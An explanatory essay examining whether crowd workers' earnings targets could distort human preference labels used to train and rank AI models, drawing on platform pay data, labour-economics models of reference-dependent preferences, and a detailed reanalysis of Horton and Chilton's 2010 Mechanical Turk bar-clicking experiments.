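# Income targeting among crowd workers and the quality of human preference labels for training AI systems

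## Preference labels and how the people who make them are paid

Developers of AI models pay people to read two outputs from a model and say which one is better. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Developers train new models on these labels and also use them to find out which of two finished models people prefer. Crowd workers, who take small paid tasks through an online platform and choose when to start and stop, do much of the labelling.

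Suppose a crowd worker earns 50 cents per comparison, a fixed payment per task that economists call a piece rate. The worker has made $9.50 this evening and would like to make $10, which takes one more comparison. The worker may click through that last pair without reading much of it, then log off and leave the remaining pairs to somebody else. Or the worker may not care much about reaching $10 and continue as carefully as before.

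An earnings target is a sum, such as $10, that a worker aims to earn in a session, day or week, and that affects when the worker stops. A worker who stops because of one is a targeter. In 2010, experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, once the best-known marketplace for crowd work, found signs that some workers aimed for round totals. If preference labellers do the same, the result could be systematic distortion, meaning errors or gaps that skew the data towards one kind of output or one group of labellers. It could also be random label noise, meaning errors that are unrelated to what the labeller was comparing and weaken the signal without favouring anything. There may also be no effect on the data. No published study seems to have looked for earnings targets in preference-labelling records, so researchers have to infer their effect from evidence about similar work.

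### From one comparison to a trained model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write a single record as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses, and Z is 1 if the labeller preferred the first and 0 if they preferred the second. The term preference label also covers ratings of a single output, which some projects collect instead. Developers mostly use preferences where no answer is simply correct. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the usual name for this kind of training), gives examples such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder.

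With enough records in hand, the developer fits a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Fitting it requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

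which is a logistic function of the difference between the scores. Give A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula puts the chance of a choice for A at about 0.73. Scores of 9 and 8 lead to the same 0.73, because only the gap counts. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the example, a label for A moves the two scores slightly further apart, while a label for B moves them closer together by about 2.7 times as much, because the reward model had given B a lower probability. So one hasty click changes the scores only a little, but it changes them more when it goes against the pattern in the other labels.

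The developer then trains the language model itself. The model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and updates the language model on the labelled pairs. Both methods pool the labellers' work. Liu and colleagues point out that a company sees a finished model's performance late, and that this performance reflects the work of many labellers at once, so the company can hardly use it to judge how carefully any one of them worked.

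Head-to-head evaluation uses the same kind of record to rank models rather than train them. People see a prompt with answers from two different models and pick one, and evaluators turn the wins into a ranking, often by using the Bradley-Terry formula again to give each model one score. *DIAL* (2026), which studies how AI judges compare with people, draws on three such collections: 7,738 records from Chatbot Arena, 1,199 from MT-Bench and 945 from PandaLM. Chatbot Arena's voters are unpaid visitors to a public website, so earnings targets cannot affect their votes or the resulting ranking, which is one of the most closely watched.

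### Pay by the task, the hour and the study

The data company Scale AI runs a platform called Outlier, which pays weekly, by the hour or by the task depending on the project. Hourly rates range from $10 to $50, with generalists near the bottom. A recruitment page, Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, offers up to $15 an hour for work that includes reviewing and ranking model responses. Contributors set their own schedule, and most work five to ten hours a week. For specialists on per-task projects, Outlier's *Get paid to write the operations problems AI still can't solve* quotes up to $360 a task, but each one requires inventing a hard business problem, solving it and writing a program to check the answers.

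Outlier supplements base pay with bonuses it calls Missions, which add 7.5% to contributors' earnings on average and about 11% for the top quarter. Outlier describes Missions as surge pricing but doesn't state on its recruitment pages what a contributor has to do to earn one. This matters because a milestone bonus, paid for completing a set number of tasks, gives every worker a target, including those who had none of their own, while a higher rate at busy hours does not. Outlier also pays less during onboarding and during what it calls overtime phases, so a contributor may stop working because the rate fell, regardless of how much they have earned so far.

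A job advertised with an hourly figure may pay a piece rate. *Content Reviewer*, a listing on UNC Charlotte's job board for someone to rate search results, estimates earnings at $14 an hour but states that compensation depends on the tasks a worker completes.

Researchers who need labels often go to Prolific, where they set one reward for the whole study and participants receive it when they finish. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran their labelling experiments there for *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The scheme they analyse pays a base amount, plus a bonus only if the labeller passes a quality test, so the extra money rewards care rather than volume.

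Mercor, a start-up that supplies professionals to AI companies, hires by the hour. According to Fortune (2026), it took on 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80% of them in the United States. They have no set hours, and some log 10 a week while others log 40 or more. They must install time-tracking software. *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), from The Lowdown Blog, reports that the software checks that they are working during billable hours and are not using an AI to critique the AI. Mercor says it has caught some people using AI this way.

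Pay rates vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* found a median advertised rate of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Workers can earn much less than the advertised rates. Mercor's chief executive said on a podcast in September 2025 that the company's average was $95 an hour, compared with about $30 at rivals, Business Insider reported. Two months later, Mercor closed a project that paid thousands of workers $21 an hour and offered them a new one at $16, according to *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025).

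Unpaid time lowers real earnings further. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South averaged 22.7 hours a week on their platforms, 7.8 of them unpaid. Some of the US data workers quoted in Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* complain about waiting for work and unpaid training.

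How an earnings target could affect labelling depends on how labellers are paid. A labeller on a piece rate who is 50 cents short of a target can reach it sooner by reading less. A labeller who earns $15 an hour and wants $60 has to work for four hours at any speed, so the target gives no reason to rush, though it can still affect when the person logs off. In a study with fixed pay, labellers are paid once, at the end, and usually get nothing if they stop halfway. Labellers who stop at a target therefore tend to finish the study they are doing and not start another.

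### How much of the labelling people still do

The leading developers do not publish what share of their preference data comes from paid people, and no reliable overall figure exists. Public datasets give a partial view. Among those used in *JudgeProfile* (2026), UltraFeedback and Nectar contain AI preferences, while the Arena collections contain human ones. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) describes a growing reliance on AI judges, which are models that compare or score outputs in place of human labellers, and attributes it to cost.

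A current reward model can combine preference data produced in all of these ways. The one in *RightDiff* (2026) was trained on a pool of about 109,000 pairs from four public sources. In HelpSteer3, one of the four, professional labellers state a preference and write out their reasons, which makes it harder to submit a label without reading the responses. The Skywork collection relies on automatic filtering with human verification. The coding pairs were made by putting bugs into working programs, so the better version was known in advance and no one had to judge it.

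The people behind a dataset described as "human" may not have been paid per label. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares four human datasets with labels from an AI judge. One of the four, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, contains preferences inferred from Reddit votes, and Reddit users aren't paid to vote.

Human labels are still needed to correct the biases of AI judges. The literature reviewed in *Too Good to Be Real?* documents that these judges tend to favour longer answers, react to the order in which answers appear, and prefer outputs from their own model family. In *DIAL*, each record has up to 42 AI judgments and at most one human label, and the human labels are used to calibrate the judges. A distortion in such a small set of human labels could matter more than its size suggests, because calibration would carry it into the AI judgments.

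The paid workforce has changed as much as its share of the work. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between 2014 and 2017 and found that the workers, who were paid by the piece, earned a median of about $2 an hour. Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) states that the marketplace closed permanently on 30 September 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* reports that Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people to train models. It also cites a 2023 estimate that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models to do their tasks.

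At the top of the market, buyers want specialists. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports that platforms offer professionals $100 an hour or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour to attorneys. The work also differs from clicking quickly through comparisons for fifty cents each. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026; in Chinese, "their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows a writer it calls Katya onto a Mercor project, where several hundred people were inventing questions for a chatbot, writing the ideal answer to each and listing the criteria that made it ideal. One task took hours, so a person doing this work finishes only a handful in a day, and even the last one before quitting time is a large piece of work that other people then review.

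Income targeting fits lower-paid generalist work better than expert work. Scale AI cut a team of generalist contractors in the autumn of 2025, but an Outlier advertisement dated 2026 still offers $15 an hour for ranking model responses. An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch of spending about five hours a day, for around three days, comparing pairs of answers. Outlier reports more than 900,000 contributors and more than $600 million in total payments, or roughly $670 per person. Many of those people presumably signed up and did little, but for a large number of contributors the work provides modest side income, and someone earning this way might plausibly think "another $10 tonight". The inference from earnings targets to label quality therefore applies most strongly to general-purpose comparisons and ratings by part-time workers, and much less to expert criteria, AI-labelled pairs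 and volunteer votes.

### How often labellers agree

Careful people often disagree about which output is better, and any effect of earnings targets would have to be distinguished from that ordinary disagreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 separately judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts picked the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three did so on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.428. It was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348).

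Other projects report different rates of agreement, partly because their labelling tasks differ. Human labellers in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, while the AI judges agreed with each other on more than 90%. In *SocialArena* (2026), three labellers chose from four options for each pair instead of two. All three chose the same option on 39% of items, two of the three agreed on 53%, and all three chose differently on 8%. Three people guessing at random would all agree about 6% of the time. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation and were unanimous on about a quarter of the items.

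The Bradley-Terry formula helps interpret such numbers. If every pair of outputs divided the population 83 to 17, two labellers drawn at random would agree with probability 0.83² + 0.17², or about 0.72, close to the experts' agreement rate on research reports. So frequent disagreement is compatible with a fairly strong common preference, and a minority label need not be a mistake. Liu and colleagues cite preference noise rates above 20% in many datasets, and also stress that these tasks typically have no true label, since two labellers can legitimately want different things.

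This makes careless work hard to see. If one label in twenty were a coin flip and the rest were as consistent as those of the 16 experts, the agreement rate would fall from 71.4% to about 69.3%. Switching from legal questions to questions about art changes the rate by more than that. To find hurried labels near $10, someone would need to know how much a worker had earned at the time of each label, which an overall agreement rate doesn't show.

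### The inference in four premises

To get from "some online workers aim for a sum" to "preference data are distorted", four things have to be true together.

1. Labellers hold earnings targets. Needing money for something is not enough. Katya was saving for the first and last month's rent on a flat, which is a definite sum, but nothing in her account suggests that she meant to earn a set part of it each day. The browser plugin that Hara and colleagues relied on did store a daily goal for some Mechanical Turk workers, and the goal was in working time, not dollars.

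2. The targets govern when labellers stop. Plenty of other things end a session: tasks run out, the rate drops, dinner is ready. Mercor cancelled Katya's first project days after she joined. When the next offer came, on a Sunday evening, she took it and worked until she had to sleep. Fear that the work would vanish seems to have set her hours, and under that fear a person works straight past any target.

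3. Stopping at a target, or getting close to one, changes the labels. It could do so by altering who contributes how many of them, if people who stop early have different tastes from people who stay. It could also make the last few comparisons before the target less careful. Liu and colleagues model a careless labeller as someone who flips a coin, and carelessness of that sort produces only random label noise. A systematic distortion would need the hurried labeller to lean one way, for example towards whichever answer looks longer.

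4. The change survives into the model or the evaluation. Between the labeller and the finished product a developer may collect several labels for each pair, discard suspicious ones and mix in AI judgments, and a reward model that learns from many thousands of comparisons can average out a fair amount of error that has no direction.

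## What an earnings target is, and what can be mistaken for one

Some labellers who stop at $10 are aiming for it, while others are tired or work at a rate that makes $10 an easy total to end on. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a definition of a target that predicts what workers with one do when pay changes. Economists define an earnings target as an amount below which an extra dollar is worth more to the worker than it is above, so the value of doing one more task drops at the target.

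### The value of the next dollar

The idea became prominent with Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, who concluded that inexperienced drivers, at least, set a loose daily income target and quit once they reach it. The usual formal statement comes from Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*. In their model a person cares about what the money buys and what the work costs, and also about doing better or worse than a reference point. A shortfall hurts more than an equal surplus pleases, which is called loss aversion. Suppose a worker does n tasks, earns Y, has a target T and bears an effort cost C(n). If only income has a reference point (Kőszegi and Rabin give effort one too), the worker's utility is

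$$U = \begin{cases} Y - C(n) + \eta\lambda\,(Y-T) & \text{if } Y < T \\ Y - C(n) + \eta\,(Y-T) & \text{if } Y \ge T \end{cases}$$

Here η is the weight the worker puts on gains and losses, and λ, which is greater than 1, is how many times as much a loss counts as an equal gain. Each dollar adds 1 + ηλ below the target and 1 + η above it. If η is 1 and λ is 3, those values are 4 and 2, so a dollar counts twice as much below the target as above it.

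### A labeller with a $10 target

Suppose a labeller has a target of $10, and the nth label of the evening takes effort equivalent to n cents, so 1 cent for the first label and 40 cents for the fortieth. Each dollar earned counts double until the total reaches $10. The labeller does another label whenever the pay is worth at least as much to them as the effort.

At 20 cents a label, each label is worth 40 cents to this worker, because pay counts double until the total reaches $10. The worker stops after the 40th label, with $8. At 25 cents, each label is worth 50 cents, which would justify continuing to the 50th, but the total reaches $10 at the 40th. The worker stops there, because the 41st label would be worth only 25 cents and take 41 cents' worth of effort. At 30 cents, 33 labels earn $9.90. The next label is worth 40 cents, because 10 cents of its pay still counts double, so the worker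 does it and stops with $10.20. At 40 cents, the worker reaches $10 with the 25th label but continues through the 40th, because up to that point the pay is worth the effort even when it counts only once.

| Pay per label | Labels without a target | Labels with a $10 target | Earnings with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 20 | 40 | $8.00 |
| 25 cents | 25 | 40 | $10.00 |
| 30 cents | 30 | 34 | $10.20 |
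| 40 cents | 40 | 40 | $16.00 |

This target never makes the worker produce less than they would without one, and at low pay it doubles their output, even though people tend to think of a target as a reason to quit early. That result comes from the assumption that the target makes money below $10 more valuable. If the target instead made money above $10 less valuable, it would cut output.

Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, works out the general pattern. A targeter stops short of the target when the rate of pay is below a certain level and goes past it when the rate is above a second, higher level. Between these boundaries, the targeter stops on reaching the target T, after T/w tasks at a rate of w, so a 1% raise leads to 1% less work (a labour supply elasticity of −1). In the example, the boundaries are about 22.4 and 31.6 cents, a ratio of √2. The gap depends on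 how much more the worker values dollars below the target than dollars above it. If the difference were only 10%, the boundaries would be about 5% apart, and an employer would rarely happen to set a rate between them.

In this version of the model, the label just before $10 is worth no more than the fifth label of the evening, so the worker has no special reason to hurry at the end. Other versions give the worker such a reason. In Kőszegi and Rabin's full model, a given loss can matter more close to the target than far below it. In *The Daily Grind*, Dupas, Robinson and Saavedra (2016) consider a version in which reaching the target brings a one-off boost, which makes the final task worth much more than the ones before it.

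### Two signs of targeting

Targeting should make workers' total earnings bunch at the target. Suppose many labellers earn 25 cents a label and have the same $10 target, but tire at different speeds. Those who would otherwise have stopped between $5 and $10 all stop at $10 instead. A similar pattern was reported at round totals in the 2010 experiments on Mechanical Turk.

Targeting should also produce a range of pay in which a raise reduces output. When the rate in the example goes from 25 to 30 cents, the worker does 34 labels instead of 40. But the worker does 40 labels at both 20 and 40 cents, so an employer who tried only those two rates would conclude that pay makes no difference. A good test needs several rates close together.

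Workers can have earnings targets without showing either sign. Bunching shows up in pooled records only if many workers share a target. If one aims for $8.40 and another for $13.15, their totals will look like other workers' totals. Researchers look for bunching at round sums because people are likely to choose those independently.

Kőszegi and Rabin take the target to be what the worker recently expected to earn, which gives no reason for it to be a round number. A driver who generally makes about $200 a day has a target near $200. A raise the driver expects lifts the target too, so only an unexpected one can make the driver go home early. In Farber's version of this idea, with the example's effort costs and double-counted dollars, the worker stops at the target when pay is between 13% below and 22% above what the worker expected. Outside that range, higher pay means more work.

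Kőszegi and Rabin's theory is awkward to apply to labelling because it predicts that people behave as if they had no target when nothing is uncertain. A labeller with a posted rate and a steady supply of tasks is close to that situation, and would do 20, 25, 30 and 40 labels in the example. If such a labeller does stop at $10, the target is probably a goal they chose and kept when pay changed. People do set such goals, but this is a stronger assumption than the one in the best-known model.

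### Other reasons to stop at $10

Tiredness can be mistaken for an earnings target, because hours and earnings rise together over a session. Farber found in *Is tomorrow another day?* that New York drivers' decisions to stop depended mainly on how many hours they had worked that day and only slightly on how much they had earned. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to compare people who have worked equally long but earned different amounts. With labellers, a researcher could do this by randomising the pay per label. A worker with a $10 target would do fewer labels at 30 cents each than at 25, while a worker who has no target and stops when tired would do at least as many.

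Workers also stop when the next hour looks worse than the last one. Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, studied 27.8 million New York taxi trips from the summer of 2012. A long trip out of Manhattan pays well but leaves the driver in an area with few passengers. A driver who quits after such a trip because the next fare is far away may seem to have reached a target. Drivers also take more breaks late in a shift, which lowers average hourly earnings on long shifts and makes it look as though low pay causes long hours. A model without targets reproduced both patterns. A labeller is in a similar position when a well-paid batch runs out and only poorly paid tasks are left in the queue. A fair test would compare workers who have the same tasks available next but have earned different amounts so far.

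A worker may stop at a certain sum because they need that much cash that day. Dupas and colleagues had 259 Kenyan bicycle-taxi drivers keep logbooks, in which they recorded each day whether they needed money for something in particular and how much. Drivers became abruptly more likely to stop for the day once they had earned that amount. The researchers also held unannounced lotteries on random days, with larger prizes of 200 to 300 shillings against average earnings of about 150 on a working day. A driver who only needed the cash could have gone home early after winning one of these, but winning had no effect on how much the drivers worked. Dupas and colleagues conclude that the drivers had a target for money they had earned themselves, based on the day's need. They compare the target to a painkiller that dulls the effort until the driver reaches it, and estimate that the drivers would earn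 about 5% less without it. Researchers could run the same test on labellers by giving some of them money unrelated to their labelling and seeing whether they stop sooner.

Some people set a target for something other than money. Crawford and Meng (2008), in *New York City Cabdrivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, model drivers who have targets for both hours and income. This complicates Farber's result, since a driver who stops after a certain number of hours may have reached a target rather than become tired. A labeller who aims for 40 comparisons an evening earns exactly $10 at 25 cents each. If the rate changes to 30 cents, that labeller still does 40 and earns $12. To tell a target for comparisons from a target for hours, a researcher could keep the rate the same and make the responses longer. A labeller with a target for comparisons would then work longer, while one with a target for hours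 would complete fewer comparisons.

Platforms' withdrawal rules can also create a target. Prolific's *When can I cash out?* sets a minimum of £6 or $6, and money still waiting for approval doesn't count towards it. CloudResearch's *How Do I Cash Out*, for its platform Connect, sets a minimum of $5 and a maximum of $100 for withdrawals to PayPal. These limits apply to a balance that carries over from earlier days, while a session target applies only to that session's earnings. Suppose one worker starts the evening with nothing and another with $4. If both want to reach Prolific's minimum, the first stops after earning $6 and the second after earning $2. If both have a session target of $6, both earn $6.

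A milestone bonus has a similar effect. Without a target or a bonus, the labeller in the example stops at 25 labels, paid at 25 cents each. With a $2 bonus for completing 40, the same worker continues. The extra 15 labels cost $4.95 in effort and pay $3.75, but the bonus more than covers the difference. The worker therefore stops at 40 labels, having earned exactly $10 before the bonus. Moving the bonus threshold to 35 or 45 labels for a random half of the workers would show whether they were stopping because of it.

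Finally, employers often set pay at round numbers, which can make workers' totals round too. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2025), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, collected more than 350,000 batches of Mechanical Turk tasks posted between 2014 and 2016. The most common payment was 30 cents, followed by 5, 50, 10 and 40 cents and $1.00. A worker who does one-dollar tasks has a whole-dollar total no matter when they stop, and at 25 cents a task one total in four is a whole number of dollars. Round totals at those rates are weak evidence that the worker had a target. One remedy is to compare how many workers stop at $10 with how many stop at $9 and $11, which are just as easy to hit exactly. Another is to pay 29 cents a label, so that no total below $29 is a whole number of dollars. The targeter in the example would still stop just past $10, after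 35 labels.

### Round rates and round totals

Dube and colleagues asked whether workers cause the round rates through left-digit bias, the habit that makes $0.99 look much cheaper than $1.00. They describe the bias with θ, the weight a person gives to the leading digit alone. In earlier research, supermarket shoppers had a θ of about 0.22. A worker with the same bias would treat pay of 99 cents as about 77 cents, and pay of $1.00 as $1.00. Raising the rate from 99 cents to $1.00 would then attract many more workers, which would give employers a good reason to pay round amounts.

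They tested this with two experiments on Mechanical Turk. In 2018, about 5,000 workers checked a scanned page from an 1850 or 1860 slave census for marks in the column for fugitives. The researchers then offered each worker 6 or 12 more images at a random payment around 10 cents. In 2022, they showed about 2,800 workers a job that no one else could see, with random pay around $1.00. Workers wrote essays and chose between hypothetical jobs in 30 pairs. The paired choices were somewhat like preference labelling.

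Higher pay attracted more workers in both experiments, but reaching the round figure had no added effect. Among people who used the site more than 10 hours a week and mainly for money, acceptance was 3.2 percentage points below what the trend in pay predicted at 10 cents (standard error 2.7) and 2.4 points below at $1.00 (standard error 2.6). Left-digit bias would have pushed acceptance above the trend. Combining the two experiments, the researchers could rule out a θ above 0.10, less than half the figure for supermarket shoppers. Their *Supplemental Online Appendix* (2025) also examines tens of thousands of ordinary task batches, which workers did not take up any faster once pay reached 10 cents or $1.00. Accuracy on the census images did not jump at 10 cents either.

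Dube and colleagues conclude that the round rates come from employers. Rounding costs employers little because workers respond weakly to pay. In the experiments, a 10% raise increased acceptance by only about 1% to 2%. That weak response isn't evidence of earnings targets, since the experiments measured whether people accepted a single offer, not how long they worked.

For the same reason, the experiments can't show whether workers stop at round totals. They varied the rate for one job, but a targeter's decision also depends on how much they have already earned. A 50-cent task brings someone with $9.50 to $10, and a 37-cent task does the same for someone with $9.63, so no particular rate stands out across many workers with different totals. The labeller in the example would do 18 labels at 9 cents and 20 at 10 cents, with no jump in between, and would still stop at exactly $10 when the rate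 was 25 cents.

The result does weaken one argument for targeting. If online workers were drawn to round sums of money in general, they should have preferred 10 cents to 9 by more than a cent's worth, and they didn't. The claim that they stop at round totals therefore needs a reason specific to totals. There may well be one, because workers choose when to stop, even though the employer sets the rate. Dube and colleagues cite research showing that marathon runners' finishing times bunch at round numbers. Like a worker's earnings, a finishing time is a total that builds up along the way and that the person can aim for.

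## The 2010 Mechanical Turk experiments behind the claim

The claim that crowd workers aim for round totals goes back to Horton and Chilton's *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (2010), in which people clicked on coloured bars for a few cents. Horton and Chilton wanted to measure the lowest pay that online workers would accept. They started from the standard theory that people keep working as long as the extra pay is worth the effort. The theory fitted the workers' behaviour badly, and Horton and Chilton concluded that some workers had earnings targets.

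### Clicking for less and less

The job appeared on Mechanical Turk as "User interface test". The screen showed two narrow vertical bars, and the worker clicked on one and then the other. After each block of ten clicks, the worker saw the total earned so far and the pay for the next block, and could rest, continue or quit. Horton and Chilton didn't tell workers that this was an experiment. Everyone read the same instructions before accepting, so the pay or difficulty a worker later got could not influence who took part.

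Each block paid less than the one before. Total pay after y blocks was

$$P(y) = \bar{P}\,(1 - e^{-ky})$$

where P̄ is a maximum that the total approaches but never reaches, and k is about 0.069. With that value, ten blocks earn half the maximum, the next ten earn half of what is left, and so on. The table works this out for a maximum of 30 cents and a worker who takes six seconds per block.

| Blocks completed | Total earned | Pay for the next block | Hourly rate for the next block |
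|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 cents | 1.87 cents | $11.24 |
| 10 | 15.0 cents | 1.00 cents | $6.03 |
| 16 | 20.1 cents | 0.66 cents | $3.98 |
| 26 | 25.1 cents | 0.33 cents | $1.99 |
| 50 | 29.1 cents | 0.06 cents | $0.38 |

At a constant piece rate, someone who finds the first block worthwhile and doesn't get tired has no reason to stop. When pay falls, the same person stops once the next block pays too little. The stopping point shows their reservation wage, the lowest hourly pay at which they will do the task. A worker who quits after 26 blocks has accepted about $2.13 an hour for the last block and turned down $1.99 for the next, so their reservation wage lies between the two.

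### Workers responded weakly to time and pay

Experiment A had 92 workers, all with a maximum of 10 cents. The bars were 100 pixels apart for 42 of them and 600 pixels apart for the other 50, which raised the time per block from about 6 seconds to 11. Workers with the wider gap earned less per hour, so under this payment schedule the theory predicts that they would quit about 8.5 blocks sooner. Both groups averaged about 20 blocks, and workers with the wider gap completed 0.2 blocks more, with a standard error of 3.8.

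About three days later, Horton and Chilton ran Experiment B with 198 workers, 38 of whom had also done Experiment A. The bars were 100 pixels apart for everyone, but half the workers could earn up to 10 cents and half up to 30. Pay halved every ten blocks, so the tripled rate took about 16 more blocks to fall to the same level. Each better-paid worker should therefore have completed about 16 more blocks, or somewhat fewer for those who would have quit almost immediately at the lower rate. The better-paid group averaged 24.1 blocks and the other group 21.3, a difference of 2.8 with a standard error of 2.9. Higher pay did reduce early quitting, with 27% of the better-paid group stopping before ten blocks compared with 42% of the other.

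The same results are more striking when expressed as reservation wages, which had a geometric mean of $1.56 an hour in the high-pay group and $0.71 in the low-pay group. Workers were assigned to the groups at random, so the two figures should have been about equal. Horton and Chilton thought income targets best explained the gap. A worker who wants 5 cents needs three blocks at the higher pay and ten at the lower, so workers with targets do more when pay is low, which offsets the tendency of other workers to do less.

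But the gap in reservation wages mostly reflects workers' weak response to pay. If both groups had stopped after the same numbers of blocks, the method would have given the high-pay group a reservation wage three times as high, because its blocks paid three times as much. The actual ratio was 2.2. Anything that makes workers respond weakly to pay produces such a gap, whether or not they have income targets. The dollar figures also deserve little trust. Seven years later, in the blog post *Performative economics, or how my paper is used in wage negotiations*, Horton called the study's overall median of $1.38 an hour "a silly number" and apologised to Mechanical Turk workers for it. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) left the study out of their survey of pay experiments in *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* because it imputed workers' responsiveness to pay instead of estimating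 it directly.

One rival explanation is that each block took more effort than the last. Horton and Chilton assume that the only burden of a block is the time it takes, and blocks did take about the same time throughout. But clicking can become more tedious without becoming slower, in which case workers would do few extra blocks for better pay. Horton and Chilton consider this unlikely because workers could rest and even the most persistent finished in under 15 minutes. A rough calculation supports them. Each block would have to be almost 40% more unpleasant than the last to reduce the predicted increase from 16 blocks to 2.8. Sampling error would allow a figure as low as 6%, but even then the unpleasantness would double about every 12 blocks, or every 70 seconds of clicking.

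Workers may also have misread the schedule and expected later blocks to pay almost as well as early ones. Horton and Chilton reply that this mistake would probably have been larger in the high-pay group, which would have widened the difference in output. The screen also showed the exact pay for each block before it began.

A simpler possibility is that some workers aimed to complete a certain number of blocks, regardless of the distance between the bars or the pay. That fits both experiments, but so does an earnings target, since pay in Experiment A depended only on the number of blocks. Total output can't distinguish between these explanations, so the case for earnings targets depends on exactly where people stopped.

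### About 11 extra people

Horton and Chilton took the 99 workers who could earn up to 30 cents and rounded each total down to a whole cent. Of these totals, 33 were divisible by five, and the histogram had spikes at 15, 20 and 25 cents. Some totals, such as 4, 6 and 9 cents, were impossible because early blocks paid more than a cent each. Multiples of five make up 22% of the possible totals, so about 22 workers would have ended on one if every possible total were equally likely. Horton and Chilton put the probability of 33 or more at 0.0027.

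The evidence is about 11 extra people, and given sampling error the true excess could be anywhere from about 2 to 21. In the preprint, Horton and Chilton attribute targets to "a non-trivial fraction of subjects". In the abstract of the conference version, published later in 2010, they more cautiously refer to "at least some subjects" and call the round totals the strongest evidence. They go further than in either paper in draft slides for a March 2010 talk, where they describe targeting as "prevalent" but also call for more research to confirm it. Eleven people out of 99 are too few to justify the claim that many workers have targets, although the test misses any target that isn't a multiple of five.

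The reported probability of 0.0027 is slightly off. It is the chance of 34 or more, while the chance of 33 or more is 0.0052, using the 22% figure (5 of 23 possible totals). Recomputing the schedule gives 24 possible totals, which lowers the chance of 33 or more to 0.0026. These differences are too small to affect the conclusion. A bigger problem is the assumption that all totals are equally likely, because some totals cover more stopping points than others.

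| Total, rounded down | Blocks at which a worker has it |
|---|---|
| 5 cents | 3 |
| 10 cents | 6 |
| 15 cents | 10 |
| 20 cents | 16 and 17 |
| 25 cents | 26 to 29 |

A worker can earn 25 cents by stopping at any of four points, but 15 cents by stopping at only one. If workers were instead equally likely to stop after any number of blocks from 1 to 29, 9 of the 29 stopping points, or 31%, would give a multiple of five cents, and it would be unremarkable for 33 of 99 people to stop at one of them. If the range went up to 58 blocks, the most that anyone completed in either experiment, the share would be 16%, and 33 people would be more surprising than Horton and Chilton thought.

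The real distribution was somewhere between these. In the high-pay group, 27 people stopped before ten blocks, and the average was 24 blocks. Spreading the workers fairly evenly to match both numbers puts roughly 19 to 23 of them on multiples of five. The expected figure of 22 may therefore be about right, even though the assumption behind it is doubtful. Horton has posted the data and code, so someone could compare the number of workers at each round total with the numbers at neighbouring totals.

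Some of the 33 were probably not targeters. Workers reached totals of 5 and 10 cents after only three and six blocks. Horton and Chilton say that people who quit after a few cents presumably had no target, yet their test includes those totals. They also seem to have noticed the spikes in the histogram before testing them. If so, a low probability is weaker evidence, because other patterns would have caught their attention too.

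Rounding earnings down causes another problem. Mechanical Turk could not pay fractions of a cent, so Horton and Chilton used a lottery to pay the fractional part. A worker who had earned 25.98 cents after 29 blocks received 25 cents plus a 98% chance of one more. The test counts this worker as earning 25 cents, although they almost certainly received 26. Someone aiming for 25 cents would have stopped three blocks earlier, when their total first passed that amount.

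When several blocks gave the same whole number of cents, workers most often quit at the first of them, except at 29 cents. Horton and Chilton point out that these workers may have been extremely averse to risk, or may have suspected that the employer would keep the fractions of a cent. Either would give workers a reason to stop just after reaching a whole cent, but not to prefer 20 cents to 19 or 21.

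### Fifteen cents or ten blocks

The payment schedule makes the spike at 15 cents hard to interpret. Pay halves every ten blocks, and a worker reaches 15 cents after exactly ten blocks, or 100 clicks. A worker aiming for 15 cents therefore stops at the same point as one who has decided to do ten blocks. The low-pay group has the same problem, because its members earned exactly 5 cents for ten blocks. A maximum of 28 cents would have separated the two motives, because ten blocks would then have earned 14 cents.

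People care about round counts even when no money is involved. The Association for Psychological Science's *Students Are More Likely to Retake the SAT if Their Score Ends* describes experiments in which people who imagined running laps were more likely to say they would run another after 19 laps than after 20. A worker could easily feel the same about blocks.

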